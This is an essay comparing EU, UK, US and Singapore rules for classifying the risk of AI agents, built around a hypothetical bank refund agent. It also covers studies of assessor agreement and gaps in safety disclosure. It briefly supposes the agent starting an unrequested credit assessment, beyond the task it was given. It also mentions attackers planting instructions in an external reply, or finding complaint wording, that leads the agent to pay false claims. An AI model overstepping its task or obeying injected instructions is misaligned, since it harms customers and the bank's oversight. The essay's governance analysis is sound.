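Classifying a system by its intended purpose works well for a product with one job. But if a bank uses a general-purpose agent with a browser and access to its systems, an employee can switch the agent from scheduling meetings to assessing loans with one sentence. The vendor can prohibit customers from using the agent for credit decisions, which may formally keep it out of the high-risk class. Article 25 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by giving the provider's duties to a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The bank would then be responsible for documenting and testing software it didn't build.

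That rule fits best when somebody decides on the change. Suppose an agent investigating a refund starts estimating, without being told to, whether the customer could repay the money if the claim turned out to be false. It is now doing something close to a credit assessment, though neither the vendor nor the bank has chosen a new purpose. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, 2025) reported that the Act had already created uncertainty about how agentic AI in finance would be treated. The bank can reduce the uncertainty by giving the agent no access to income data or credit files, which is much better evidence of a narrow purpose than a sentence in the vendor's terms.

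### Britain looks at the activity

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on existing rules that set out principles and outcomes. On 24 November 2026 it explained what it expects of agents under those rules. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

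A company first has to work out whether its agent does something that needs the FCA's authorisation, in effect a licence. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists financial advice and financial promotions among the activities that may need authorisation, and a chatbot can do both without touching an account. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) is therefore a little too simple when it says an agent needs authorisation once it stops giving information and starts acting, for instance by moving money or arranging a loan.

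Some products will need authorisation from launch, and others will come to need it as they change. The FCA intends to keep assessing services as they change. This is somewhat like a tier that lapses when an agent gains new powers, except that the FCA can intervene if a company provides a regulated service without permission. A company can't avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider, because Parliament decides which services are regulated.

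The bank in the example is already authorised. The vendor probably doesn't need its own authorisation as long as it only supplies the software the bank uses to pay refunds. It would have to reconsider whether it needs one if it sold consumers a personal agent that disputed charges for them and moved money between their accounts.

The bank remains responsible for an agent it buys from a vendor. According to Albu, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. Stan reports that senior managers answer for the models in their area. So there should be an identifiable manager responsible for the refund agent whatever its tier, and naming a department won't satisfy a supervisor. Of the four regimes, this is the clearest about who is responsible for an agent as a whole,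 but a supervisor still needs the bank's records to find out who approved a particular $900 refund.

The FCA also relies on its Consumer Duty. Under it, firms must not harm customers in ways they could have foreseen, must tell them what they need to know, and must help them pursue their financial goals. The duty covers failures that payment limits do not prevent. If a fault made the refund agent reject 1,000 valid claims, customers would bear the loss, and no payment limit would stop the agent because no money would leave the bank. A risk assessment based only on the agent's power to pay would classify those rejections as safe.

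Albu reports that the FCA also wants firms to prepare for agents sent by customers. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a digital wallet it controls, and what liability they take on if they do. The FCA leaves firms to answer these questions themselves. If a bank hasn't done so before a customer's agent makes a false refund claim, it may end up in a dispute with a customer who never knew about the claim.

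There is some evidence that this flexibility encourages banks to try agents. The Star found British banks ahead of their European rivals in trialling agents for customer-facing tasks, partly because the FCA lets them experiment under supervision. One of them, NatWest, was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, which is most of what the refund agent does before it pays. This doesn't show that the trials are safe, and two banks with the same agent can still reach different conclusions about which controls are enough.

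### American examiners get a guide, and banks get no new duties

*Model Risk Management* (2026), US guidance on how banks should develop, test and monitor their models, excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published it on 17 April jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replacing guidance from 2011. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They also wrote that a bank wouldn't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance.

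The OCC addressed agents again on 4 November in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The current American government uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, so the bulletin applies even to ordinary AI systems. It introduces a framework with sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and then gives an illustrative method for sorting agents into tiers.

The OCC suggests classifying an agent by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (roughly, how much of the decision the bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight. It gives less weight to technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that is allowed to start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

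The April guidance's definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based software and agentic AI. Either exclusion would have left out an agent that pays out money by following fixed rules, yet the November framework could rank that agent above a state-of-the-art language model.

The OCC component on risk classification has a longer list of factors. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), these include reversibility, the effect on customers, data sensitivity, the scope of the agent's permissions, and how far other systems depend on it. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change.

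The refund agent's risk differs across the three main factors. A single mistake costs at most $200, so the consequences are small unless a fault repeats. The transfer of agency is large, because the agent both decides claims and pays them. Oversight is weak below the limit and stronger above it. An examiner would have good reason to scrutinize this agent more than a drafting assistant but less than an agent that releases large transfers.

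The OCC doesn't require any of this. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they aren't expected to use it to assess themselves. Even the central principle is worded as optional, saying that a bank's controls "could increase" with the consequences of failure. If the bank graded its refund agent as low-risk because the model behind it was small, it would be ignoring the OCC's suggestion without breaking a rule.

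The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, but it also says a bank should identify, measure, monitor and control whatever AI adds to its existing risks, such as operational and compliance risk. An examiner who thought the grade was wrong could therefore still ask about the payments themselves, for example how the bank would notice 1,000 false claims or what happens when the outside service returns nonsense.

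Banks will probably read the framework closely for that reason. Nine days after it appeared, Morrison Foerster sent clients a summary that described the framework as an insight into what examiners may consider. This informal influence could be considerable, but it depends on the examiner, who has to fit the inquiry to the bank's size and complexity. It also gives outsiders no minimum standard to hold the bank to.

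The framework's suggestions on records are fairly specific. A bank may record what an agent is and isn't for, who may start it, which data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. An inventory may link these limits to an owner. The framework also suggests that boards and senior management name accountable executives and an owner for each use. A bank that did all this would have most of the facts it needs to assign an agent to a tier and notice when that tier is out of date.

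The "Reporting and Transparency" component mainly concerns the bank's internal reports, which may cover important uses and their owners, incidents, exceptions to controls, and compensation for customers. Other laws and contracts may require the bank to notify outside parties, but the OCC adds no such duty. A bank could follow every suggestion without its customers or the public learning anything about the refund agent.

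### Singapore lists the factors and leaves out the scale

Singapore launched its framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), describes the framework as guidance to organisations. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

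The IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood, and lists five factors for each.

| Impact is higher when | Likelihood is higher when |
|---|---|
| The task tolerates few errors | The agent plans its own work |
| The agent sees sensitive data | The task is complex |
| It can reach external systems | External systems can reach it |
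| It can change things, or do many kinds of things | An outside party supplies or runs it |
| Its actions are hard to reverse | The whole system is complex, for example with several agents |

External systems appear under both harm and likelihood because they affect each. The refund agent sends customer data out when it queries an outside system, which affects the possible harm. If an attacker has planted instructions in the reply, the agent may pay a claim it should have refused, which affects the likelihood. ARC's "system reach" score doesn't separate these two effects.

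The factor about outside suppliers is new in version 1.5, and it makes risk depend partly on what the deployer can see. A bad payment could do the same harm whether the bank built the refund agent itself or bought it from a vendor. But with a vendor's agent, the bank may not know how the vendor processes data or when it changes the software, so the bank is less likely to catch a fault. IMDA advises deployers to ask suppliers for disclosures about an agent's capabilities, and for features such as logs of its tool calls. A supplier that can't provide them may lose business, because IMDA says the deployer should then consider an alternative or narrow the agent's job, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data.

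IMDA gives no formula for combining the ten factors and defines no tiers. Each organisation decides whether the risk that remains after its controls is tolerable. The refund agent is riskier because it involves payments, customer data and an outside vendor, and less risky because its task is narrow. The bank has to decide how to weigh these factors against each other.

It does include an example of tiers from Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own IT helpdesk software with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

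| Dayos tier | Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Correcting links between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

In ARC, an agent's autonomy helps determine its tier, whereas in Dayos the tier of each request determines how much autonomy the agent gets. This makes the tier much more useful to the people running the agent, because the same agent can reset a password on its own and be barred from making a security change a minute later. Dayos can allow so much autonomy in its lowest tier because every action there is reversible. A refund is harder to reverse, so a bank that applied the scheme strictly might have to put even a $140 payment in the second tier and have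 an employee approve it.

IMDA's advice on approvals allows either answer. It lists making payments and sending communications among the irreversible actions for which an organisation might require human approval. Applied literally, that would mean an employee checking every refund and every email, and there would be little point in having the agent. But IMDA also describes as normal an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, and it accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. The bank's $200 rule is compatible with the framework if the bank can explain why it chose $200.

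In another case study, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, runs its monthly payroll with an agent. The human resources director is responsible for setting a ceiling on the total transfer before each run, and hardware blocks anything beyond the agent's authority. If a manager at the bank set a daily ceiling on refunds in the same way, there would be a record of who had accepted how much risk.

IMDA recommends telling users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for. It also recommends logging agents' actions, recording delegations of authority, and giving every agent a unique identity tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tying agents to a department or a supervising agent is convenient for a company with thousands of them, but an investigator may then be able to trace an action only to a team or another piece of software.

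### One agent, four answers

Suppose the bank raises the refund limit to $2,000. In the EU, the agent's class doesn't change. In Britain, the bank needs no new authorisation, though the responsible manager would have to show that the controls are still adequate. An American examiner could treat the new limit as a material change that requires another assessment. Under Singapore's factors, the impact of an error has gone up.

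Suppose instead that the bank leaves the limit alone but lets the agent approve or refuse small overdrafts. This could well involve less money than the first change, but in the EU it would very likely move the agent into the high-risk class. The other three regimes have no such sharp threshold, but would ask the bank to reconsider the risk that customers are wrongly refused or lent more than they can repay.

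A single tier for the refund agent would not mean the same thing in all four places. A bank that operates in all of them can keep one description of the agent, covering its purpose, powers, limits, supplier and owner, and use it to work out the consequences in each place. Hsu and colleagues' Profile already holds much of this information, but the EU would also need a precise statement of purpose, and Britain would need the name of a senior manager.

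| | EU: AI Act | UK: FCA guidance | US: OCC framework | Singapore: IMDA framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it bind? | Yes; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Explains existing rules, which bind | No new duties for banks | No |
| What it classifies | AI systems, in four classes | Activities, by whether they need authorisation | Banks' uses of AI, in illustrative tiers | Uses of agents, with no set scale |
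| Main factors | Intended purpose | What the agent does | Consequences, transfer of agency, human oversight | Five factors for impact, five for likelihood |
| Disclosure | People know they are dealing with AI; more for high-risk uses | Information consumers need; disclaimers about the limits of AI advice | Mostly reports inside the bank | Users know the agent's powers and data access |
| Records | High-risk: automatic logs, kept at least six months | Evidence that the firm understands the agent's autonomy, risks and controls | Suggested: inventory, purpose, limits | Recommended: logs, agent identities, delegations |
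| Named responsibility | High-risk: competent people assigned to oversight | Senior managers | Suggested: accountable executives and use owners | Recommended: a user, department or supervising agent |
| The refund agent | Probably transparency class | Bank fully responsible; vendor probably needs no authorisation | More concern than a drafting assistant, less than an agent releasing large transfers | Payments, data and vendor raise the risk; the narrow task lowers it |

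## Do assessors agree on the tier, and does it predict harm?

No published study appears to have tested whether independent assessors put the same AI agent in the same risk tier, or whether agents in higher tiers cause more harm. The paper on the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* reports no such test and says that users may interpret the scores differently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* says that its framework for developing agents, the Trustworthy Agent Development Lifecycle (TADL), has no empirical validation yet. Hsu and colleagues list closely related questions as future research.

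This is a serious gap if tiers are supposed to mean the same thing to everyone who uses them. If two banks run the same refund agent and only one calls it high-risk, the difference reflects the assessors more than the agents. And if high-tier agents are no more dangerous than the rest, the strictest duties fall on the wrong deployments.

### Measuring agreement and prediction

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two assessors give the same grade, but it can be misleading. Suppose each assessor puts 90% of agents in Tier 3 and 10% in Tier 2 at random, without looking at them. They will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

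κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance alone would produce agreement on 82% of agents and the two assessors agreed on 91%, kappa would be only 0.5. Chance agreement could be high under ARC because it gives the top tier to any agent with a single high score. Two assessors could agree on most tiers simply because most agents end up in the top tier.

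A tier has predictive validity if it forecasts later harm. A fair test would grade agents at launch and then compare incidents among agents with similar controls, or also count the harmful actions that the controls blocked. The duties attached to the tiers distort a count of incidents alone. For example, if people approve every payment by Tier 3 agents and nobody watches the Tier 1 agents, both groups might cause equal harm even though the tiers were right.

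### The closest studies of agreement

The most direct experiment on agreement, reported in *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), predates today's agents. Aiken had 361 people recruited online classify real AI systems from short descriptions. They made 1,831 classifications, each using one of four frameworks. Aiken called a result consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level.

Three of the frameworks graded only autonomy and impact. With the best of them, respondents rated impact consistently for five of the eight systems and autonomy consistently for only two. Across all four frameworks, the average respondent matched the experts' answer 51% of the time. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other too, so Aiken considers accuracy a weaker measure than consistency.

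The result for autonomy is worrying because nearly every scale for agents relies on that dimension. But the respondents were members of the public working from a paragraph of text, so the result may not hold for a bank's risk team. Respondents did better when they had a summary of the framework in front of them, and when the levels of autonomy had descriptive names (perception, decision and action) instead of "low", "medium" and "high".

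Specialists with a narrower task have agreed much more often. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, eight raters assessed 25 threats. Each rater scored 21 factors per threat, and the researchers calculated the severity band from those scores. Pairs of raters produced the same band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, although with so few threats the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98. The raters had practised on two examples and knew which system design to assume, whereas an assessor at a bank would first have to find out what the agent can do.

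In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how much credit near misses received. In ARC, a one-level disagreement can change the tier if one assessor scores a dimension 2 and the other scores it 3. The paper's two assessors disagreed mostly where documents described a control but nothing they could inspect showed that it was in force. Assessors of the refund agent would face the same problem if the bank's policy mentioned a $200 limit but nobody could find it in the payment software.

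Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of one large company a web tool for classifying AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Each employee classified a different system, so the study doesn't measure whether assessors agree. In the second phase, 21 of 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions. In the first, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system when the question was about its intended use, and this often led them to the wrong class. People whose systems had many functions often struggled to classify them confidently, which suggests that general-purpose agents may also be hard to classify.

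Language models can also do the classifying, as in AURA, where a model proposes the scores. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) used a model to sort 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices into the Act's risk classes. Two of the researchers checked its work and found errors in 15% of cases. The errors they describe all put high-risk uses in the low-risk class. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier scored 0.85 out of 1 on high-risk systems, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Software like this might apply a scale more consistently than people do, but that helps little if it tends to rate risks too low.

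### Evidence about later harm

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest to testing prediction, by comparing 1,901 AI incidents with companies' own risk disclosures. In about half of the incidents that the researchers could match to a type of risk, no company involved had previously disclosed that type. The standard was generous, since disclosing the right type of risk counted even if the company was referring to a different AI system.

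The study gives some reason to doubt any tier that depends on the deployer listing everything that could go wrong. However, it doesn't show whether companies rank their risks correctly, and a company may know about a risk without publishing it.

*CORTEX* (2025) instead uses incidents to set the scores. A vulnerability gets the highest likelihood score, 5, if its type is among the most frequently reported quarter of types in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. This bases the scores on real events but doesn't test whether they predict later ones. The database also counts reports rather than failures per deployment, so a fairly safe tool with millions of users can look more dangerous than an unsafe one with a hundred.

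### Checking ARC against its own rubric

The ARC paper scores seven typical agents to illustrate its framework, and tells readers to score their own systems. The seven profiles are still a useful consistency check, because the people who wrote the rubric did the scoring.

| Profile | Dimensions scored 3 | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | 28 | 3 |
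| Tool-using agent | System reach, data egress paths | 25 | 3 |
| Physical agent | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 23 | 3 |
| Decision support | Data sensitivity | 17 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | None | 15 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | None | 14 | 2 |
| Code autocomplete | None | 14 | 2 |

The transaction agent's score for action authority looks like a mistake. The paper describes this type of agent as executing purchases and payments, yet gives it a 1, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory". The rubric defines a 3 as "full transaction execution authority", and that score would put the agent in Tier 3. Its current score puts it one tier below a decision-support tool that only gives advice.

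According to the paper, a tool that only suggests code should be in Tier 1, but the sample autocomplete tool scores 2 for persistence, because it remembers the session, and 2 for data sensitivity, because it may see confidential code. Either score alone puts it in Tier 2. If even autocomplete doesn't qualify for Tier 1, the three-tier scale has only two tiers in practice.

The refund agent fits two of the paper's profiles. One is the autonomous agent (28 points, Tier 3), whose examples include customer service agents that resolve tickets independently. The other is the transaction agent (15 points, Tier 2), which handles payments and claims. An assessor who began with the agent's type could therefore start from either tier. Scoring the refund agent directly gave 23 points and Tier 3, the same as the profile for physical agents, which include surgical robots and self-driving cars.

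### The refund agent on three scales

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* classifies the university's own AI systems as Low, Moderate or High risk. A system can be High because it handles sensitive data, works across important systems without human oversight, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. If the bank adopted these levels, the refund agent would be High for the irreversibility of its actions alone. But Stanford lists customer service chatbots as Moderate, so an assessor who went by the examples could easily rate the agent Moderate.

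The criteria also overlap. A tool qualifies for a level if it meets "any of the following" criteria, so a read-only tool that searches patient records qualifies as both Low and High. Stanford gives no explicit rule for such cases, though a careful assessor would presumably choose the higher level.

| | ARC | Stanford | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grade measures | Risk | Risk | Autonomy |
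| What decides it | The highest of twelve scores, or full autonomy | Data, actions, oversight, exposure | What the agent does alone, and who takes over |
| Refund agent | Tier 3, the top tier | High, the top level | T3, the second-highest of five tiers |
| What follows | Outside validation, continuous monitoring | Human oversight, annual review, a tested kill switch | The bank or supervisor decides, using the rest of the Profile |

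The first two grades agree but lead to different controls. Stanford advises requiring human approval for spending and for external communications. The refund agent would then need an employee's approval to pay $140 or email a customer, whereas under ARC it could do both without approval once the other controls were in place.

The third grade only sounds like ARC's, since an agent that could read records but never move money could also be a T3. Other scales make the labels harder still to compare:

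| Label | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | ARC | The highest risk |
| Tier 3 | *Recursive Governance* | The lowest risk |
| Tier 3 | Dayos, the automation company | Requests the agent may not handle at all |
| High | Stanford | The top level of three |
| High | *Trustworthy Agentic AI* | The second-highest tier of four, below "Critical" |
| High risk | EU AI Act | A legal class that depends mainly on purpose |

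A vendor could truthfully tell a bank that its agent is "Tier 3", and the bank still wouldn't know whether to worry. Even the word "reversible" is ambiguous. Hsu and colleagues class a payment as irreversible, while *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats harm from managing financial accounts as recoverable. Both can be right, because a payment may be impossible to undo even when the damage it causes can be repaired.

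### What ordered grades leave out

"Low", "medium" and "high" are ordinal grades, which rank risks without measuring the distances between them. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a grid combining grades for likelihood and severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and that it can do worse than chance when the most likely harms are the mildest.

Suppose a bank rates a yearly chance of failure as "low" below 10% and "medium" from 10% to 50%, and rates any loss between $100,000 and $1 million as "medium". One agent has a 9% chance of losing $900,000, for an expected loss of $81,000. Another has a 12% chance of losing $110,000, for an expected loss of $13,200. The second agent gets the worse grade although its expected loss is about a sixth as large. Cox's concern may well apply to agents, since a refund agent is likely to make small mistakes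 often and catastrophic ones rarely.

Adding up ordinal scores causes further problems. ARC's blast radius scale goes from one user to a department to the whole enterprise or the public. The first step might multiply the number of affected people by 50 and the second by 10,000, but each adds one point. The refund agent's query to an outside service also counts twice, under system reach and under data egress. ARC avoids some of these problems because the total doesn't decide the tier.

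### Tiers with numbers behind them

In a memo that draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, Caputo and colleagues propose basing tiers on the estimated probability and severity of harm wherever possible, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. This method is easy to try on the refund agent.

Suppose the agent handles 20,000 claims a year and wrongly pays 0.2% of them, at an average of $90. That costs the bank $3,600 a year. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a fault that pays out 1,000 false claims at $200 each, the expected annual loss rises by $2,000. Capping refunds at $10,000 a day and catching the fault within a day would reduce that $2,000 to $100. The bank could then compare the saving with the cost of the cap, which it couldn't do using an ordinal scale.

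Caputo and colleagues describe two ways to use such estimates. A company could have a risk budget and choose the cheapest safeguards that keep it within that budget. Or a regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier, whatever they cost. This might be wiser when nobody knows how well the safeguards work or when the regulator doesn't trust the company's calculations.

The estimates may be badly wrong. If the bank found one wrongful payment in a sample of 500, its best estimate would be 0.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%. At that rate, wrongful payments would cost nearly $20,000 a year. The memo therefore recommends safety buffers to keep uncertain cases from being placed in a lower tier, with larger buffers where the possible harm is greater.

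Some harms don't fit the method. Caputo and colleagues consider damage to fundamental rights inherently hard to quantify and suggest basing the tiers for such damage on a set of representative scenarios. Fundamental rights are much of what the EU's AI Act protects. Even for the refund agent, the figures above leave out customers whose valid claims it refused.

Numerical estimates are useful because people can check them. After a year, the bank can compare its 0.2% estimate with what reviewers found. A year is too short to check the 1% estimate, because the fault usually wouldn't occur in that time even if the estimate were correct. Checking it would take records from many banks.

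### Grades that start too low or go out of date

A company that grades its own agent usually saves money by rating it low-risk. Hsu and colleagues expect banks and vendors to tend towards favourable classifications, and Caputo and colleagues warn that competitive pressure to cut corners will be strongest for the leading systems, which are also the riskiest. The EU AI Act leaves room for this. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), its criteria are often abstract, so providers and deployers have to do part of the risk assessment themselves.

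An assessor could describe the refund agent too mildly without lying. Under the action classes that Hsu and colleagues define, a refund belongs in "Move funds". An assessor might instead choose the class before it, "Transact—bounded", because the agent's payments are capped at $200. Hsu and colleagues consider that class partially reversible, and their examples are holds, card blocks and trades that someone can still cancel.

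Their remedy is to grade by evidence and disregard any claim without it. The two assessors who scored security controls similarly gave a control the lower score when the case was unclear. A company therefore scores lower if it is vague. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether such measures are enough.

A grade that was right at launch can also become wrong. ARC's paper describes its result as a static snapshot and advises repeating the assessment after significant changes. Stanford requires owners to reclassify a system when its capabilities change, and to review High systems every year. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a Profile lasts at most one month, and they mention the option of cancelling every Profile automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it. Expiry dates are cruder than a list of triggers, but they work even when nobody notices that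 a system has changed.

That matters because the risk can rise even while the tools, model and limits of the bank's refund agent stay the same, for instance if criminals discover a form of complaint that reliably fools it. Caputo and colleagues would reassess a system when the threats around it change, such as when someone finds a new way past a model's safeguards.

Keeping tiers current is even harder where staff can build agents themselves. Teams at the payments company Stripe continuously create and modify agents on a platform where those agents can use more than a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues propose a single assessment of the limits such a platform enforces, which each agent's Profile could then rely on. This would save a great deal of work, but one mistake in that assessment would undermine every Profile that relies on it.

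### What a rough scale is good for

*Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that ran Aiken's experiment, assumes that a framework is of little use unless it leads people to classify systems consistently and accurately. That standard is fair for a tier that decides legal duties, but too strict for a supervisor choosing which 20 of 500 agents to inspect first. A scale that is usually within one level of the right answer would do better than picking at random, and a wrong choice would waste little more than a visit.

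Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, cite a count of at least 74 AI risk taxonomies and say that regulators can't readily compare audits as a result. They propose basing severity grades on test results. In one example, an early version of GPT-4 revealed an email address in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompting became more adversarial, and fixed cut-offs converted those rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. Two auditors who ran the same test should reach similar grades. The cut-offs are still a matter of judgement, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call theirs a first-pass calibration.

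A rough scale is also easier to correct if the scores behind it are public. Readers can see that ARC's transaction agent scored 1 for action authority and dispute that score, which they couldn't do if the paper had published only "Tier 2". This is a good reason to use tiers to sort agents and start arguments about them, but it doesn't justify exempting an agent from basic controls just because one assessor put it in the bottom tier.

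Agreement between assessors would be fairly easy to measure. Hsu and colleagues plan to have different institutions classify the same example deployments and see whether they use the same words. Testing whether tiers predict harm would take longer, because researchers would need to know each agent's tier and controls at the time of every incident, and deployers hold most of that information.

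## How much can outsiders see of an agent?

People outside the companies that build and run an agent can learn about it mainly by reading what those companies publish and, with some products, the reasoning that the agent writes out as it works. Companies publish far more about what their agents can do than about how safely they do it. The written reasoning can reveal a lot about a single decision, but newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down.

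### What the AI Agent Index found

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the public could learn about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates found through searches with language models. An agent qualified if it could work with little supervision, plan towards a broad goal, change things through its tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available and usable without programming skills, and either attract a lot of public interest or come from a major developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants with tools, 13 are platforms on which businesses set up their own agents, and five mainly operate a browser or a device.

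The refund agent wouldn't qualify, because it does one narrow job. But its vendor might well have built it on one of the 13 business platforms, and the bank would then start from the same documents the researchers searched.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, from its price to its emergency stop. Each researcher took particular fields across all the agents, which helps keep the entries comparable. A second person reviewed every answer, and the team found discrepancies in only 37 of 1,350. This is weaker evidence of agreement than if two people had filled in each field independently, because it is easier to accept an existing answer than to arrive at the same one. The team used only public information and didn't test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% replied, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

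Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, the types of risk evaluated, internal test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, rewards for reporting bugs, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for more than half of the entries in these fields.

| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms (13) | 69 of 104 | 66% |
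| Browser agents (5) | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat assistants (12) | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| All 30 | 135 of 240 | 56% |

Across all 45 fields, 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%) were empty. Outside the safety fields, only about 8% were. So companies document their agents, but the gaps are mostly in the safety information that a risk assessor needs.

An empty field doesn't always mean a company is hiding something. There may have been no incidents to report, or the developer may have run good safety tests without publishing them. Still, 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and an outsider can't tell which of those developers ran tests.

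According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents show "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers have disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The website doesn't name the other nine or define "frontier", so 4 of 13 is harder to check than 4 of 30. The count of four also depends on what qualifies as an evaluation of the agent itself. The paper's entry for Claude Code points to a section on agentic misuse in the safety document for the underlying model, and elsewhere the paper counts only two systems with their own safety document.

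In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer argues that many developers focus on the language model and disclose little about the agent built on top, although the agent's planning, tools and memory also affect how safely it behaves. Even if an AI company published excellent evidence that its model refuses to help criminals, the bank would still not know how often the refund agent fails to check for an earlier refund.

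Business platforms tend to publish security certificates instead. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. A data security certificate is useful to a bank, but an agent that keeps customers' data secure can still refund the wrong people.

### Filling in a tier from public documents

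A supervisor who tried to put the refund agent in a tier without asking the bank or the vendor anything would find some of the inputs in public documents. These would mostly describe the product rather than its deployment.

| Input | What public documents might show | Who knows the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The advertised use | The bank: what staff use it for |
| Autonomy | The range of settings on offer | The bank: the settings it chose |
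| Power to act | The tools the platform supports | The bank: the agent's credentials and the $200 limit |
| Data | The kinds of system it can connect to | The bank: which records it reads; the vendor: where the data goes |
| Memory | The general design | The vendor: what it keeps, and for how long |
| Model | Usually the family, such as GPT or Claude | The vendor and the AI company: the exact version and the date of each update |
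| Scale | Almost nothing | The bank: how many claims and customers |
| Reliability | Rarely any test of the agent | The vendor: its own tests; the bank: errors found in use |

The supervisor would find the EU's AI Act easiest to apply, because the Act defines an agent's intended purpose largely by what the provider writes about it. The TrustX framework would be much harder to apply, because it depends on the authority and data the agent actually has.

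An agent's autonomy depends partly on how the customer sets it up. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms operate at autonomy levels L1 or L2 while someone is designing an agent, and often at L3 to L5 once it is running. They rated the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. If a supervisor did the same, every agent on a platform would get the same high grade, including one that needs approval for every payment. Going by the default settings could be worse, because it could grade an agent too low. HubSpot's agents, for example, ask for approval by default, but a customer can have them start automatically and run without it.

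More openness from vendors would solve only part of the problem, because several of the most important inputs are decisions the bank makes after it buys the agent. Staufer and colleagues call an agent on a platform like HubSpot's a joint product, in which the platform can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Neither could fill in the whole table alone, so a regulator would have to ask both.

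Some gaps also matter for duties that don't depend on a detailed tier. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with AI, and business platforms generally left this disclosure to the customer. Disclosure is the main duty attached to the refund agent's probable class, so a bank in the EU shouldn't assume that the vendor has handled it.

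### Public or confidential?

Some secrecy is sensible. If the bank announced that no employee looks at refunds of up to $200, fraudsters would know to claim $199. But anyone judging the agent's risk needs to know the $200 limit.

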